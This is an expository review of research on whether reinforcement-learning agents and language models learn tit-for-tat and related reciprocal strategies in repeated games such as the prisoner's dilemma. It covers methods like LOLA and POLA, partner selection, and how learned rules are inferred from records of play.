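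To test the method, Morri and colleagues froze the two policies, combined them with the switching rule, and trained PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, against the combination. They used three repeated games with labelled moves. In the stag hunt, players get the highest reward by hunting together but do badly if they hunt alone. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and whoever names the lower one gets a bonus at the other's expense. The table gives the two players' combined reward at the end of training.

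| Game | Highest possible | PPO with itself | PPO with an agent that only cooperates | PPO with the frozen switching agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 8.00 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 13.4 | 19.3 |

The prisoner's dilemma gives the clearest evidence. With this study's payoffs, a learner gets 4 by defecting on an agent that always cooperates and only 3 by cooperating, and PPO learned to exploit such an agent. But it learned to cooperate with the frozen switching agent, so that agent's rule must have been conditional. The stag hunt gives weaker evidence, because hunting is the best reply even to a partner that always hunts.

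These games do not test the method where helping takes many steps. Morri and colleagues tested that in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Clean Up, but the switching agent kept learning during the test. PPO removed somewhat more dirt with the switching agent (189 ± 22) than with another PPO agent (160 ± 40), but the ranges overlap and there were only five runs. Combined reward was higher with the agent that only cooperates (18 ± 5) than with any other agent, including the switching agent (16 ± 2). Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment helped less because the players mainly needed to coordinate.

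The switching agent often punished its partner by zapping it, which stops the partner from acting for five steps. It attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when two cooperative agents trained together. A zapped player cannot clean, so an observer who counts only cleaning could think that a punished player is refusing to help.

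## What kind of training produces agents that reciprocate?

Lerer and Peysakhovich programmed their agent to retaliate, and Eccles and colleagues rewarded theirs for matching a partner's behaviour. Selfish agents trained without either feature usually learn to defect against each other in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. A few kinds of training change this, though not all of the resulting agents play tit-for-tat (TFT).

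### Why selfish learners usually defect

As Wolfe and Plotkin show, an agent gains by cooperating with a reactive partner only if the partner's reciprocity, r = p − q, is above c/b, which is ½ with the payoffs used here. (The partner cooperates with probability p after the agent cooperated and q after it defected.)

An untrained agent rarely meets a partner with such a high r. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, r exceeds ½ in one case in eight. Most partners therefore push the agent towards defection, and the agent does the same to them. Once a partner defects whatever happens, r is 0 and cooperating with it just lowers the agent's payoff.

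A conditional rule is worth learning only if it also earns more than both unconditional ones. The table gives the average total that three rules earn over ten rounds with different mixtures of partners.

| Partners | AllC | AllD | TFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All AllD | −20 | 0 | −2 |
| All TFT | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Half AllC, half AllD | 0 | 20 | 9 |
| Half TFT, half AllD | 0 | 2 | 9 |

TFT earns more than both unconditional rules only in the last row. When every partner plays TFT, AllC does just as well, and when no partner responds to the agent, AllD does best. The agent needs varied partners, including some that respond to what it does.

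Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained several kinds of Q-learning agent against a fixed tit-for-tat player and against another learner. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. If later rounds count for enough, optimal play against tit-for-tat is to cooperate every time, so an agent can learn it without learning to retaliate.

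The agents had more trouble against another Q-learner. Sandholm and Crites say this was because the other learner kept changing and did not start with a policy designed to encourage cooperation, whereas TFT has r = 1 from the first round. The agents that did best saw longer histories, stored their estimates in tables instead of recurrent networks, and explored for longer.

### Anticipating the partner's next learning step

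Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tackled this with LOLA, which makes each agent anticipate how its partner will learn. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected discounted rewards. A naive learner moves its parameters in the direction that most increases its own reward:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here α is the step size and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase the reward it would get after its partner takes one naive learning step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂ and η is the partner's step size. Approximating this to first order, and keeping only the effect that θ₁ has through the partner's step, gives

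θ₁ ← θ₁ + α[∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂]

The added term multiplies ∇₂V₁, which is how much the agent gains or loses when its partner's policy changes, by ∇₁∇₂V₂, which is how the agent's policy alters the direction in which its partner learns.

A small example shows why this can lead to TFT. Suppose the agent is reactive, with probabilities p and q, and its partner cooperates with probability x whatever the agent does. With the usual payoffs, and ignoring the first round,

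V₁ = 4x − 2[px + q(1 − x)]

V₂ = 4[px + q(1 − x)] − 2x

The partner's gradient is 4(p − q) − 2, so the partner cooperates more when p is higher and less when q is higher. The table shows the two parts of the agent's own gradient.

| | Gradient for p | Gradient for q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive part | −2x | −2(1 − x) |
| Part that LOLA adds | +4η(4 − 2r) | −4η(4 − 2r) |
| Total when x = ½ and r = 0 | −1 + 16η | −1 − 16η |

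A naive agent lowers both p and q, which leads to AllD. If η is above 1/16, a LOLA agent raises p and lowers q, which leads towards TFT. By cooperating more with a partner that cooperates, it gives up some payoff now to make cooperation more attractive to that partner.

Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs with memory-one policies. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of −1 per round, and mutual defection gave −2. The ratio c/b was ½, as it is here. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. In most runs, the LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the first round and after their partner cooperated, and to defect after it defected.

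"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also reports the probability that agents played TFT, which was 81.0 per cent for LOLA and 20.8 per cent for naive learners. The 20.8 per cent can't be the share of naive pairs that cooperated as TFT pairs do, because the average reward would then have been about −1.8. It seems closer to a baseline that a pair of defectors can reach on this measure, so the 81.0 per cent needs some caution too. The rewards and the learned probabilities are better evidence.

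LOLA trains an agent to influence how its partner learns. Two LOLA agents usually learn TFT together, but against a naive learner, LOLA agents averaged −1.28 while their partners averaged −1.54. TFT never outscores its partner, so in at least some of these runs the LOLA agents must have learned a different rule that takes more than an equal share.

Foerster and colleagues also trained recurrent networks with LOLA in Coins. About 80 per cent of the coins these agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour. The figure fell to about 60 per cent when each agent had to estimate its partner's policy from the partner's moves instead of reading the partner's parameters. But a recurrent network has no five-entry table to inspect, and the main results include no game against a scripted defector, so the agents could have been taking their own coins whatever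 their partners did.

LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false in self-play, where both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent updates as if it could shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. It proposes update rules that are consistent with each other. Another successor, summarised in *LOQA* (2024), combines LOLA with a more stable method that has stronger convergence guarantees.

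### The proximal version and its test against a defector

Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA may update two neural networks very differently even when they behave identically, because the networks can store the same behaviour in different parameters. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA always produced TFT when the policy was a table, but often produced unconditional defection when it was a neural network. Even rewriting the table in different coordinates, which leaves the set of possible policies unchanged, made LOLA fail completely.

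Their remedy, proximal LOLA or POLA, measures the size of a learning step by how much behaviour changes. If L₁ is the agent's expected reward with the sign reversed, the new parameters are

θ₁′ = arg min over θ of [L₁(π_θ, π₂′(θ)) + βD(π_θ₁, π_θ)]

Here π₂′(θ) is the policy the partner would move to if the agent adopted θ, D measures how much the agent's new behaviour differs from its old, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Every term depends on what the policies do, so how a network stores them no longer matters. Computing this exactly is usually impossible, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with many small gradient steps.

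For the simplest version of the game, Zhao and colleagues counted a pair as having found TFT if it earned more than 80 per cent of the best joint reward and both agents cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other defected. A reactive agent with p = 1 and q = 0.6 would qualify. Its r is 0.4, but c/b is about ½ with the payoffs they used most, so a selfish partner would do better by defecting on it. Two grim agents that made no mistakes would also qualify, because the criterion leaves out p_DC. Zhao and colleagues call their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and also give the full probabilities.

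The more complex agents were recurrent networks that could use the whole history of the game. After training, they cooperated with each other almost all the time. The researchers tested these agents differently, by playing the learned policies against a rule that always defects. The agents defected with high probability and earned close to the best possible reward of 0. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

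They ran the same test in Coins, using a script that defects by taking the shortest path to every coin. The POLA agents mostly left each other's coins alone in self-play, and scored close to 0 against the script, which is again the best they could do. That score rules out AllC, but an agent that grabs every coin could also get it, so it takes the cooperation in self-play to rule out AllD. Like other tests against AllD, this one does not distinguish TFT from grim trigger.

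### Letting agents choose their partners

LOLA and POLA change how an agent learns, while *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) keeps ordinary Q-learning and changes who plays whom. In each round, every agent could see what all the others had done in their last game and chose one of them to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The chosen agent could not refuse. With random pairing instead, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped.

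Choosing partners gives agents a reason to cooperate even before anyone retaliates, because agents earn only by playing and cooperators are chosen more often. Cooperation still developed slowly. For the first 2,500 episodes, the agents defected while learning whom to choose. They then learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, and exploited them. After about 5,000 episodes, exploitation fell as more agents began to defect on partners that had defected in their last game. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome at about 10,000 episodes and the outcome of most games after 15,000.

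Anastassacos and colleagues report how many agents followed each rule, rather than how often agents cooperated after each kind of history. The two measures give similar information here because an agent deciding whether to cooperate saw only its partner's last move, so it could learn just four deterministic rules: always cooperate (AllC), always defect (AllD), tit-for-tat (TFT), or the reverse of TFT. The number of TFT agents rose quickly once the agents had become good at choosing partners, and it peaked when cooperation stabilised.

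But the last move an agent saw might have been against a different agent, in which case copying it is indirect reciprocity. When a TFT agent defected against a defector, the other agents saw only the defection and chose that agent less often. AllC agents avoided this penalty and earned more than the agents that punished defectors.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar rule without letting agents choose their partners. Their agents learned to cooperate with partners that had a good reputation, meaning that the partner's last act was to cooperate. They show that this rule is stable if the discount factor times the chance of seeing the partner's reputation is above c/b. The agents in their simulation already defected on partners with bad reputations and only had to learn what to do with good ones. That may be why they succeeded and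 the randomly paired agents of Anastassacos and colleagues, which had to learn both halves of the rule at once, failed.

With a higher exploration rate, meaning more random moves, the population went through the stages faster but ended up less cooperative. The agents had not reached cooperation even after twice as many episodes when the rate was too low.

### Training against a mixed pool

Weis and colleagues varied the agents' training partners directly. In their main experiment, learning agents spent half their episodes with partners that followed random fixed rules and half with another learning agent, without being told which kind of partner they had. Agents trained with either a standard reinforcement-learning method or a new one learned to cooperate with other learners, on average over ten runs.

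Training the agents only with another learner led to mutual defection instead. So did keeping the same pool but giving each agent its partner's identity at the start: the five probabilities if the partner was a fixed rule, or a label if it was a learner. Baker's method similarly keeps agents uncertain about how much reward they share, and his agents learned to reciprocate less reliably when he removed that uncertainty.

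Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation as a chain of steps. Varied partners teach an agent to find the best reply within an episode, which leaves it open to extortion, as their experiment with a frozen agent showed. When both agents have learned to extort, each pushes the other to cooperate more. To check the last step, they took two agents already trained to extort and trained them against each other. Cooperation rose both within episodes and over training.

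If this account is right, an agent that knows its partner's identity doesn't need to adapt during the episode, so its partner can't exploit that adaptation to extort it. The experiment without the pool is harder to interpret because it also removed the new method's usual initial training on games between random fixed rules.

The two experiments show which conditions produce cooperation, but not what rule the cooperating agents follow. In the main results, the agents that played against particular fixed rules had trained only on the pool of fixed rules and had never learned to cooperate with another learner. An agent trained on the full mixture would probably still defect against both AllC and AllD, unlike TFT, which cooperates with AllC.

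### Populations that reach generous tit-for-tat

Variety can also come from differences in how fast the agents learn. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with random values of p and q. At every step, each agent played all the others and moved its p and q in the direction that most increased its average payoff. When all the agents learned at the same rate, the population ended at AllD. When some learned faster than others, it ended at generous TFT.

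In both populations, every agent's q first fell to its minimum, leaving almost no forgiveness. The faster learners also lost much of their p. Slow learners that started with a high p had changed little by the time the others were defecting. Against defectors, p hardly affects an agent's payoff, so there was little pressure to lower it further. The population with different learning rates therefore still contained some agents with high reciprocity when every q had reached its minimum.

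What happens next depends on how reciprocity is distributed across the population. Wolfe and Plotkin prove two results for this stage. If every agent's r is below c/b, the population certainly goes to AllD. (Their exact condition allows some agents to be slightly above it.) And if q stays at its minimum, the population goes to TFT whenever the average of

(br − c)(1 + r)

over all agents is positive. With b = 4 and c = 2, a TFT agent contributes 4 to this average and an AllD agent −2. A population made up of only these two kinds therefore goes to TFT if more than a third of it plays TFT.

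In the full simulation, q rises from its minimum. Once an agent's partners are reciprocal enough to make cooperation worthwhile, the agent gains by forgiving more as well as by returning cooperation. The population moves past TFT and settles where q is close to 1 − c/b, the level of generosity Nowak and Sigmund proposed. There r equals c/b, so an agent gets the same payoff whatever it does and has no reason to change.

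Neither of the two simulated populations met the theorem's conditions when forgiveness reached its minimum. The one with equal learning rates met the condition for AllD later, and in the other, forgiveness rose again before the population met the condition for TFT. A large population with equal learning rates also reached something like generous TFT when small random disturbances were added to each update, but a single pair of learners still ended in mutual defection.

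### Q-learners and win-stay-lose-shift

The agents in that population, like the agents that chose their partners, could respond only to their partner's last move, so they could not have learned grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS). When Q-learners can also respond to their own last move, theory predicts that they will not settle on TFT. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* finds that, of the 16 deterministic memory-one rules, only WSLS, grim and AllD can be stable when both players learn and use the same rule. Geng and colleagues identify the same two cooperative rules by a different method.

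TFT drops out because it is not the best reply to itself after a mistake. If one of two cooperating TFT agents defects by accident and the other retaliates, they take turns defecting. The one that retaliated earns 4, −2, 4, −2 and so on, which is worth 11.6 at a discount factor of 0.9. If it forgives, it earns 2 in every round, which is worth 20. A Q-learner makes random moves throughout training, so it meets this situation repeatedly and learns to forgive. It ends up playing AllC, so its partner no longer has a reason to cooperate.

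Geng and colleagues find that WSLS is stable only if the discount factor is above c/(b − c). An agent that defects on a WSLS partner gains c at once but loses b − c in the next round, when both defect, and then both go back to cooperating. With the payoffs used here, b = 4 and c = 2, the threshold is 1, so WSLS is never stable. If b were 8, a discount factor above ⅓ would be enough.

Grim only needs a discount factor above c/b, but it becomes unstable when agents explore little and value the future highly. In the simulations, the agents reliably learned WSLS. Some started from AllD, which is also stable, and left it because each update used a limited sample of games and was therefore partly random. Foerster and colleagues used either exact gradients or batches of 4,000 games, which leave little or no such randomness. This may be one reason their naive learners kept defecting.

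LOLA agents can learn TFT despite this result because they do not simply learn the best reply. They could have learned any memory-one rule, including WSLS, so their choice of TFT is more informative than the same choice by agents that had only four rules to choose from.

Geng and colleagues also describe two cases in which cooperation is a poor measure of reciprocity. In the first, Q-learners with no memory play one-shot games. If they begin with optimistic estimates and explore in less than about 29 per cent of their moves (for c/b = ½), they can settle into cooperating most of the time, but only because they try defection too rarely to value it correctly. In the second, agents learn to choose among whole reactive rules. The population passes through AllD and TFT to generous TFT, and then cycles between generous TFT, AllC and the reverse of TFT. Cooperation stays close to 100 per cent throughout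 the cycle, even as the agents' reciprocity changes from positive to negative and back.

### Berries that nobody shared

Nguyen and colleagues trained four berry-collecting agents in an environment designed to encourage sharing, but the agents learned to hoard. To learn to share, an agent had to discover that dropping a berry might lead another agent to drop a different one, and that this second berry might raise the first agent's reward at the end of the episode. Nothing in the training made that discovery more likely, since all four agents were learning at once, none of them already returned favours, and most stayed in their own quarter of the map. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the hoarding to the difficulty of linking early acts to late rewards, but the lack of a partner that returned favours could explain it equally well. Adding a scripted agent that always returned a berry would help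 to distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence consists of training curves showing that the agents stopped sharing with one another. The curves can't show whether an agent would have shared with a partner that had just given it something, because the agents gave almost nothing by the end of training.

### How the studies checked for reciprocity

The next table compares the evidence. It leaves out Baker's agents, which faced both AllD and AllC.

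| Study | Evidence about the learned rule | Did the cooperating agents face a scripted defector? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foerster and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | All five probabilities of the policy | Not in the main results |
| Foerster and colleagues, Coins | Share of own-colour coins | Not in the main results |
| Zhao and colleagues, recurrent networks | Cooperation in self-play, defection against a defector | Yes, in both games |
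| Anastassacos and colleagues | Number of agents using each of four rules | No |
| Weis and colleagues | Cooperation during training, and two altered training set-ups | Not in the main results |
| Wolfe and Plotkin | Every agent's p and q | No |
| Geng and colleagues, repeated game | Rules read from the learned values | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Training curves | No agents learned to cooperate |

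When an agent's whole policy is a short list of probabilities, testing it against a defector would add little. The list already includes p_DC, which the agent would hardly ever use against a partner that always defects. For a recurrent network, researchers have to produce the relevant histories and watch what the agent does. Of the studies in the table, only the one by Zhao and colleagues did this with agents that had learned to cooperate.

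## Can the rule be inferred from records of play, and do language models follow it?

Some trained agents store their whole rule as a short list of probabilities. People and language models have no such list to read, so researchers often have only records of their games and must infer the rule from the moves.

### Counting what follows each outcome

The simplest method is to count how often the agent cooperates after each history. To estimate p_CD, a researcher finds every round in which the agent cooperated and its partner defected, and calculates how often the agent cooperated in the next round. Repeating this for the other three histories gives all four probabilities without assuming that the agent follows any named rule.

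Counting can give badly wrong results when the records come from different players or different conditions. In the two examples below, every player cooperates at random, either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, without responding to any earlier move. In the first example, each player's rate is independent of the partner's. In the second, both players in a game have the same rate, perhaps because they read the same instructions. The table shows what a researcher would find by pooling all the games.

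| | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | Reciprocity | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each player has a separate rate | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Both players share a rate | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

In the first example, a cooperative move usually comes from a player with the high rate, who will probably cooperate again, so the players seem to repeat their own moves. In the second, the partner's move also helps to identify the rate, so the players seem to reciprocate too. More games would not remove either effect, so the researcher has to analyse each player or condition separately, or control the partner's moves.

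### Scoring a list of rules

Another approach starts from a list of candidate rules. In *exact matching*, the researcher checks whether each rule would have produced all the agent's moves, given the previous round. Several rules may pass. The method does not allow for mistakes, so a tit-for-tat (TFT) agent that errs in 5 per cent of its moves would fail to match TFT in about 40 per cent of ten-round games.

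A *likelihood* makes that allowance. Suppose an agent follows rule k but makes the opposite move with probability ε. If the rule predicts all but m of the agent's n moves, the probability of those moves, given the partner's, is

L_k = (1 − ε)^(n − m) ε^m

In an example ten-round game, both players cooperate for eight rounds, the partner defects in round 9, and the agent defects in round 10. With ε = 0.05, the likelihoods are as follows.

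| Rule | Wrong predictions | Likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TFT | 0 | 0.599 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 0.599 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0 | 0.599 |
| Generous TFT (g = ½) | Round 10 could go either way | 0.315 |
| AllC | 1 | 0.032 |
| AllD | 9 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

The record is strong evidence against AllC and AllD but cannot separate the first three rules. If all six rules were equally common, the probability that the agent plays TFT would be 28 per cent. If the partner had returned to cooperation in round 10 and the agent had then cooperated in an eleventh round, TFT would have become 19 times as likely as grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS). If the agent knew that round 10 was the last, it might have defected for that reason alone, and none of the six rules allows for this.

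Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used likelihoods of this kind to estimate how common each rule was among people. Let φ_k be the share of people who follow rule k, and L_ik the likelihood of person i's moves under that rule. The method finds the shares and the error rate that maximise

Σ_i ln(Σ_k φ_k L_ik)

They found that AllD and TFT together accounted for most of the play.

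An estimate of this kind describes a group better than it describes any one member. Suppose the method finds that half the group plays TFT and a tenth plays grim. For the person with the record above, TFT is then five times as likely as grim, but this difference comes entirely from other people's records, because the person's own moves fit both rules equally well.

The result also depends on which rules the researcher lists. If some people follow a rule that isn't listed, the method assigns them to the closest listed rules and treats the remaining differences as mistakes.

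### What people seem to play

Breitmoser (2015) argued in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity* that the usual lists leave out the most important human pattern. In data from four experiments, he found that people mostly cooperated after mutual cooperation, mostly defected after mutual defection, and chose more or less at random after the players' moves differed. He called this pattern *semi-grim*. In its pure form, the probabilities of cooperating are (1, θ, θ, 0), with the same θ whichever player defected.

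In TFT, p_CD is 0 and p_DC is 1, but a semi-grim player treats the two situations alike. Such a player still responds to its partner. By the measures used here, its reciprocity and persistence are both ½, whatever θ is. The "no reciprocity" in Breitmoser's title therefore fits the comparison between p_CD and p_DC better than the partner's overall effect.

A mixture of people with fixed rules could produce similar averages, but Breitmoser also reported the semi-grim pattern for individuals, which is harder to explain by a mixture.

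Dal Bó and Fréchette provide evidence on the other side in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019). They asked people to design strategies that would play in their place. The chosen strategies included TFT and grim trigger, while WSLS was not common. People might write down a tidier rule than they would otherwise play, but they found that asking for strategies had a negligible effect on behaviour. So at least some people choose TFT when they have to commit to a rule, which is compatible with others playing something closer to semi-grim.

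### Ten thousand games between language models

Han and colleagues used both counting and exact matching to study five commercial language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20. They ran 10,000 ten-round games, with each model playing only against itself, and divided the games equally among the models, ten payoff scales, five languages and four combinations of personas.

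The prompt described a criminal interrogation and included the number of rounds, which was ten. The players chose between "Option A" and "Option B" and tried to keep their total penalty low. In the basic version, the penalty was 2 each if both cooperated and 6 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 0 and the other got 10. Each player's prompt also contained one line, hidden from its partner, that described the player as either cooperative or selfish.

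The table below gives the results for the three contrasts. For comparison, the last row shows a TFT player that makes the wrong move 20 per cent of the time.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
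| TFT with 20% errors | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Persistence exceeded reciprocity in all five models, though only narrowly in Claude. Qwen cooperated slightly less after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. TFT with random mistakes cannot produce any of these patterns, because its persistence is still zero. Claude's reciprocity and persistence are nearly equal, so its p_CD and p_DC are also nearly equal, as in semi-grim play.

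But some of the persistence comes from pooling players with different personas. Qwen cooperated in 7 per cent of its moves when the prompt called it cooperative and in 80 per cent when the prompt called it selfish. If Qwen's players had cooperated at random at those two rates, regardless of what happened in the game, their persistence would still have been about 0.54, compared with the 0.75 that Han and colleagues measured. Calculating the contrasts separately for each persona would show how much persistence remains.

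The reciprocity figures may have a similar problem, because both players in a game always had the same payoff scale. Grok cooperated in 27 per cent of its moves at the smallest scale and 91 per cent at one of the larger ones. If the calculation pools all ten scales, players that cooperated at random at Grok's average rate for each scale would have a reciprocity of about 0.17, almost as high as the reported 0.19. Grok's positive score is therefore weak evidence that it responded to its partner. Pairing each model with a scripted partner would avoid the problem.

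### A label for every game

Han and colleagues also assigned each player's ten moves to one of four rules: AllC, AllD, TFT or WSLS. If exactly one rule matched the moves, they assigned that rule. If several matched, a small neural network chose among them. If none matched, the network chose the closest of all four. They had trained it on simulated games in which players following the four rules sometimes made mistakes.

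This analysis included a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which brought the total to 24,000 sets of moves. Of these, 2,277 were labelled TFT, but 94.6 per cent of those did not exactly match any of the four rules. TFT was the only rule that matched in about 120 cases. Of the sets labelled WSLS, 97.1 per cent did not exactly match any rule.

Only 120 players were labelled TFT, but more may have followed it. When both players cooperated throughout, AllC, TFT and WSLS all matched. No game with several matching rules received the TFT label, and about 4,200 of them received the AllC label, so any TFT players in those games were counted as unconditional cooperators. Many of the players labelled TFT may also have been following a different rule. Grim trigger wasn't on the list, so a grim player had to receive one of the other labels.

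The network was also less accurate when players made more mistakes. It identified the right rule in 98.5 per cent of simulated games that resembled its training data, but in only 81 per cent when a fifth of the moves were mistakes. Claude and GPT departed from the nearest rule at about that rate, in two of every ten moves on average. Players that tossed a coin for every move would depart from the nearest of the four rules only about three times in ten.

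For these reasons, Han and colleagues claim only that a game *resembles* a rule, not that the model was following it. Ten moves are too few to reliably tell the rules apart within a single game, however many ten-round games are collected.

### The same game in different units

Han and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether the size of the payoffs matters, so they multiplied every penalty by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. Because this leaves the incentives unchanged, a player that cares only about its penalties has no reason to play differently when they are 0, 20, 60 and 100 instead of 0, 2, 6 and 10.

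All five models did play differently. The next table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns show its cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus its rate with the selfish one, in percentage points. The first of these covers the two scales where no penalty was above 1, and the second covers the other eight.

| Model | Cooperation across scales | Persona effect, small penalties | Persona effect, larger penalties |
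| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

With small penalties, every model cooperated more when its prompt described it as selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues suggest that the interrogation story may be ambiguous, because a "cooperative" suspect might be cooperating with the police. That could explain why Qwen and Grok always reversed the instruction, but not, by itself, why Claude and Gemini reversed it only when the penalties were small.

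The labels also changed with the scale of the penalties. Between the smallest and the largest penalties, Grok's share of AllD labels fell from 67 to 9 per cent, and its share of AllC labels rose from 18 to 79 per cent. Gemini's share of TFT labels rose from 7 to 14 per cent. Two studies that each used a single scale could therefore report very different strategies for the same model.

Much of the change was already present in round 1, before the players had any history to respond to, so it must come from the prompt. Across the scales, Grok's cooperation in that round varied by 76 percentage points and Gemini's by 37.

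It isn't clear what in the prompt caused these differences in cooperation. The researchers checked one possibility with Gemini by writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two. This changed cooperation by only about 1 percentage point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 10 points. Grok's cooperation ranged from 14 to 100 per cent across the scales in English, but only from 39 to 77 per cent in Chinese. The Chinese and Arabic prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the players to maximise a reward, so the researchers do not attribute differences between languages to language alone.

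### Changing the opponent

A model that plays only against itself may rarely encounter the histories in which different rules call for different moves. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models with a wider range of partners. Sixteen played one another, and the other nine, which were more advanced, played scripted opponents such as TFT, grim trigger, AllC and AllD. Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected.

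| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Affonso's class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | Grudge-holder |
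| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | Unconditional defector |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocal |

These differences are much larger than those in the self-play study. The two Claude models cooperated almost 90 percentage points more often after cooperation than after defection, which Affonso describes as close to TFT. A difference this large rules out anything like unconditional cooperation.

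The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much less convincing. Affonso compares the grudge-holders to grim trigger because they cooperated after fewer than 3 per cent of defections, while the Claude models in the other class did so after 4 to 9 per cent. But TFT never cooperates after a defection, so a figure of 0.3 per cent fits TFT as well as it fits grim. GPT-4.1 is also below 3 per cent, yet it is classed as a strict reciprocator. Only p_DC distinguishes TFT from grim, and the table's first column combines it with p_CC.

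The announced end of the game also complicates the comparison. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and more than 54 per cent of rounds up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Against a steady cooperator, a player that followed TFT until round 10 and then defected would cooperate after only eight of the opponent's first nine moves, or 89 per cent. Some of the gap between the Gemini and Claude models may therefore come from last-round defection, which has nothing to do with holding a grudge. Calculating p_DC from rounds 2 to 9 only would test this.

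Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but also notes that it may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. Another possible explanation is that it was playing TFT, which ignores the round number and so would cooperate in the last round with opponents that had just cooperated and defect against the rest. Separating the final-round results by type of opponent would help to decide between these explanations.

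The exact figures also warrant some caution because they combine ten games, including public goods games in which cooperation means contributing to a common fund. The nine advanced models played each combination of game and opponent only once. The paper also gives a total of 51,906 trials, fewer than the 54,560 it reports for the games among the other sixteen models alone.

### Generous and extortionate partners

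*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used scripted partners less extreme than AllC and AllD. The generous partners help sustain mutual cooperation, while the extortionate ones cooperate just often enough to make the agent's cooperation worthwhile and keep the larger share of the payoff. Each of five small models played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of two generous and two extortionate partners.

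The researchers subtracted each model's cooperation rate with extortioners from its rate with generous partners. The difference was 0.53 for Qwen3-8B, 0.33 for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.02 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. These three are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before choosing. For the other two models, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, the difference averaged −0.03.

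A model can have a low score even if it is maximising its own payoff. William Press and Freeman Dyson, who discovered this kind of extortion, showed in 2012 that an extortioner's partner maximises its own payoff by always cooperating, although the extortioner gains even more. Jung and colleagues call steady cooperation with extortioners "passive compliance", but a purely selfish player could also cooperate steadily. A TFT player would copy the extortioner's defections even though this lowered its own payoff.

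They also calculated p_CC − p_CD, the fall in cooperation after a defection, which is 1 for TFT. Llama scored −0.28, so it cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. This Llama is smaller and older than the one Affonso tested, but both responded in the opposite direction to TFT.

The results for Qwen models show no such agreement. The small Qwen model distinguished clearly between generous and extortionate partners, while the much larger one studied by Han and colleagues showed slightly negative reciprocity. The models differed in size and training, and the researchers used different prompts and partners, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

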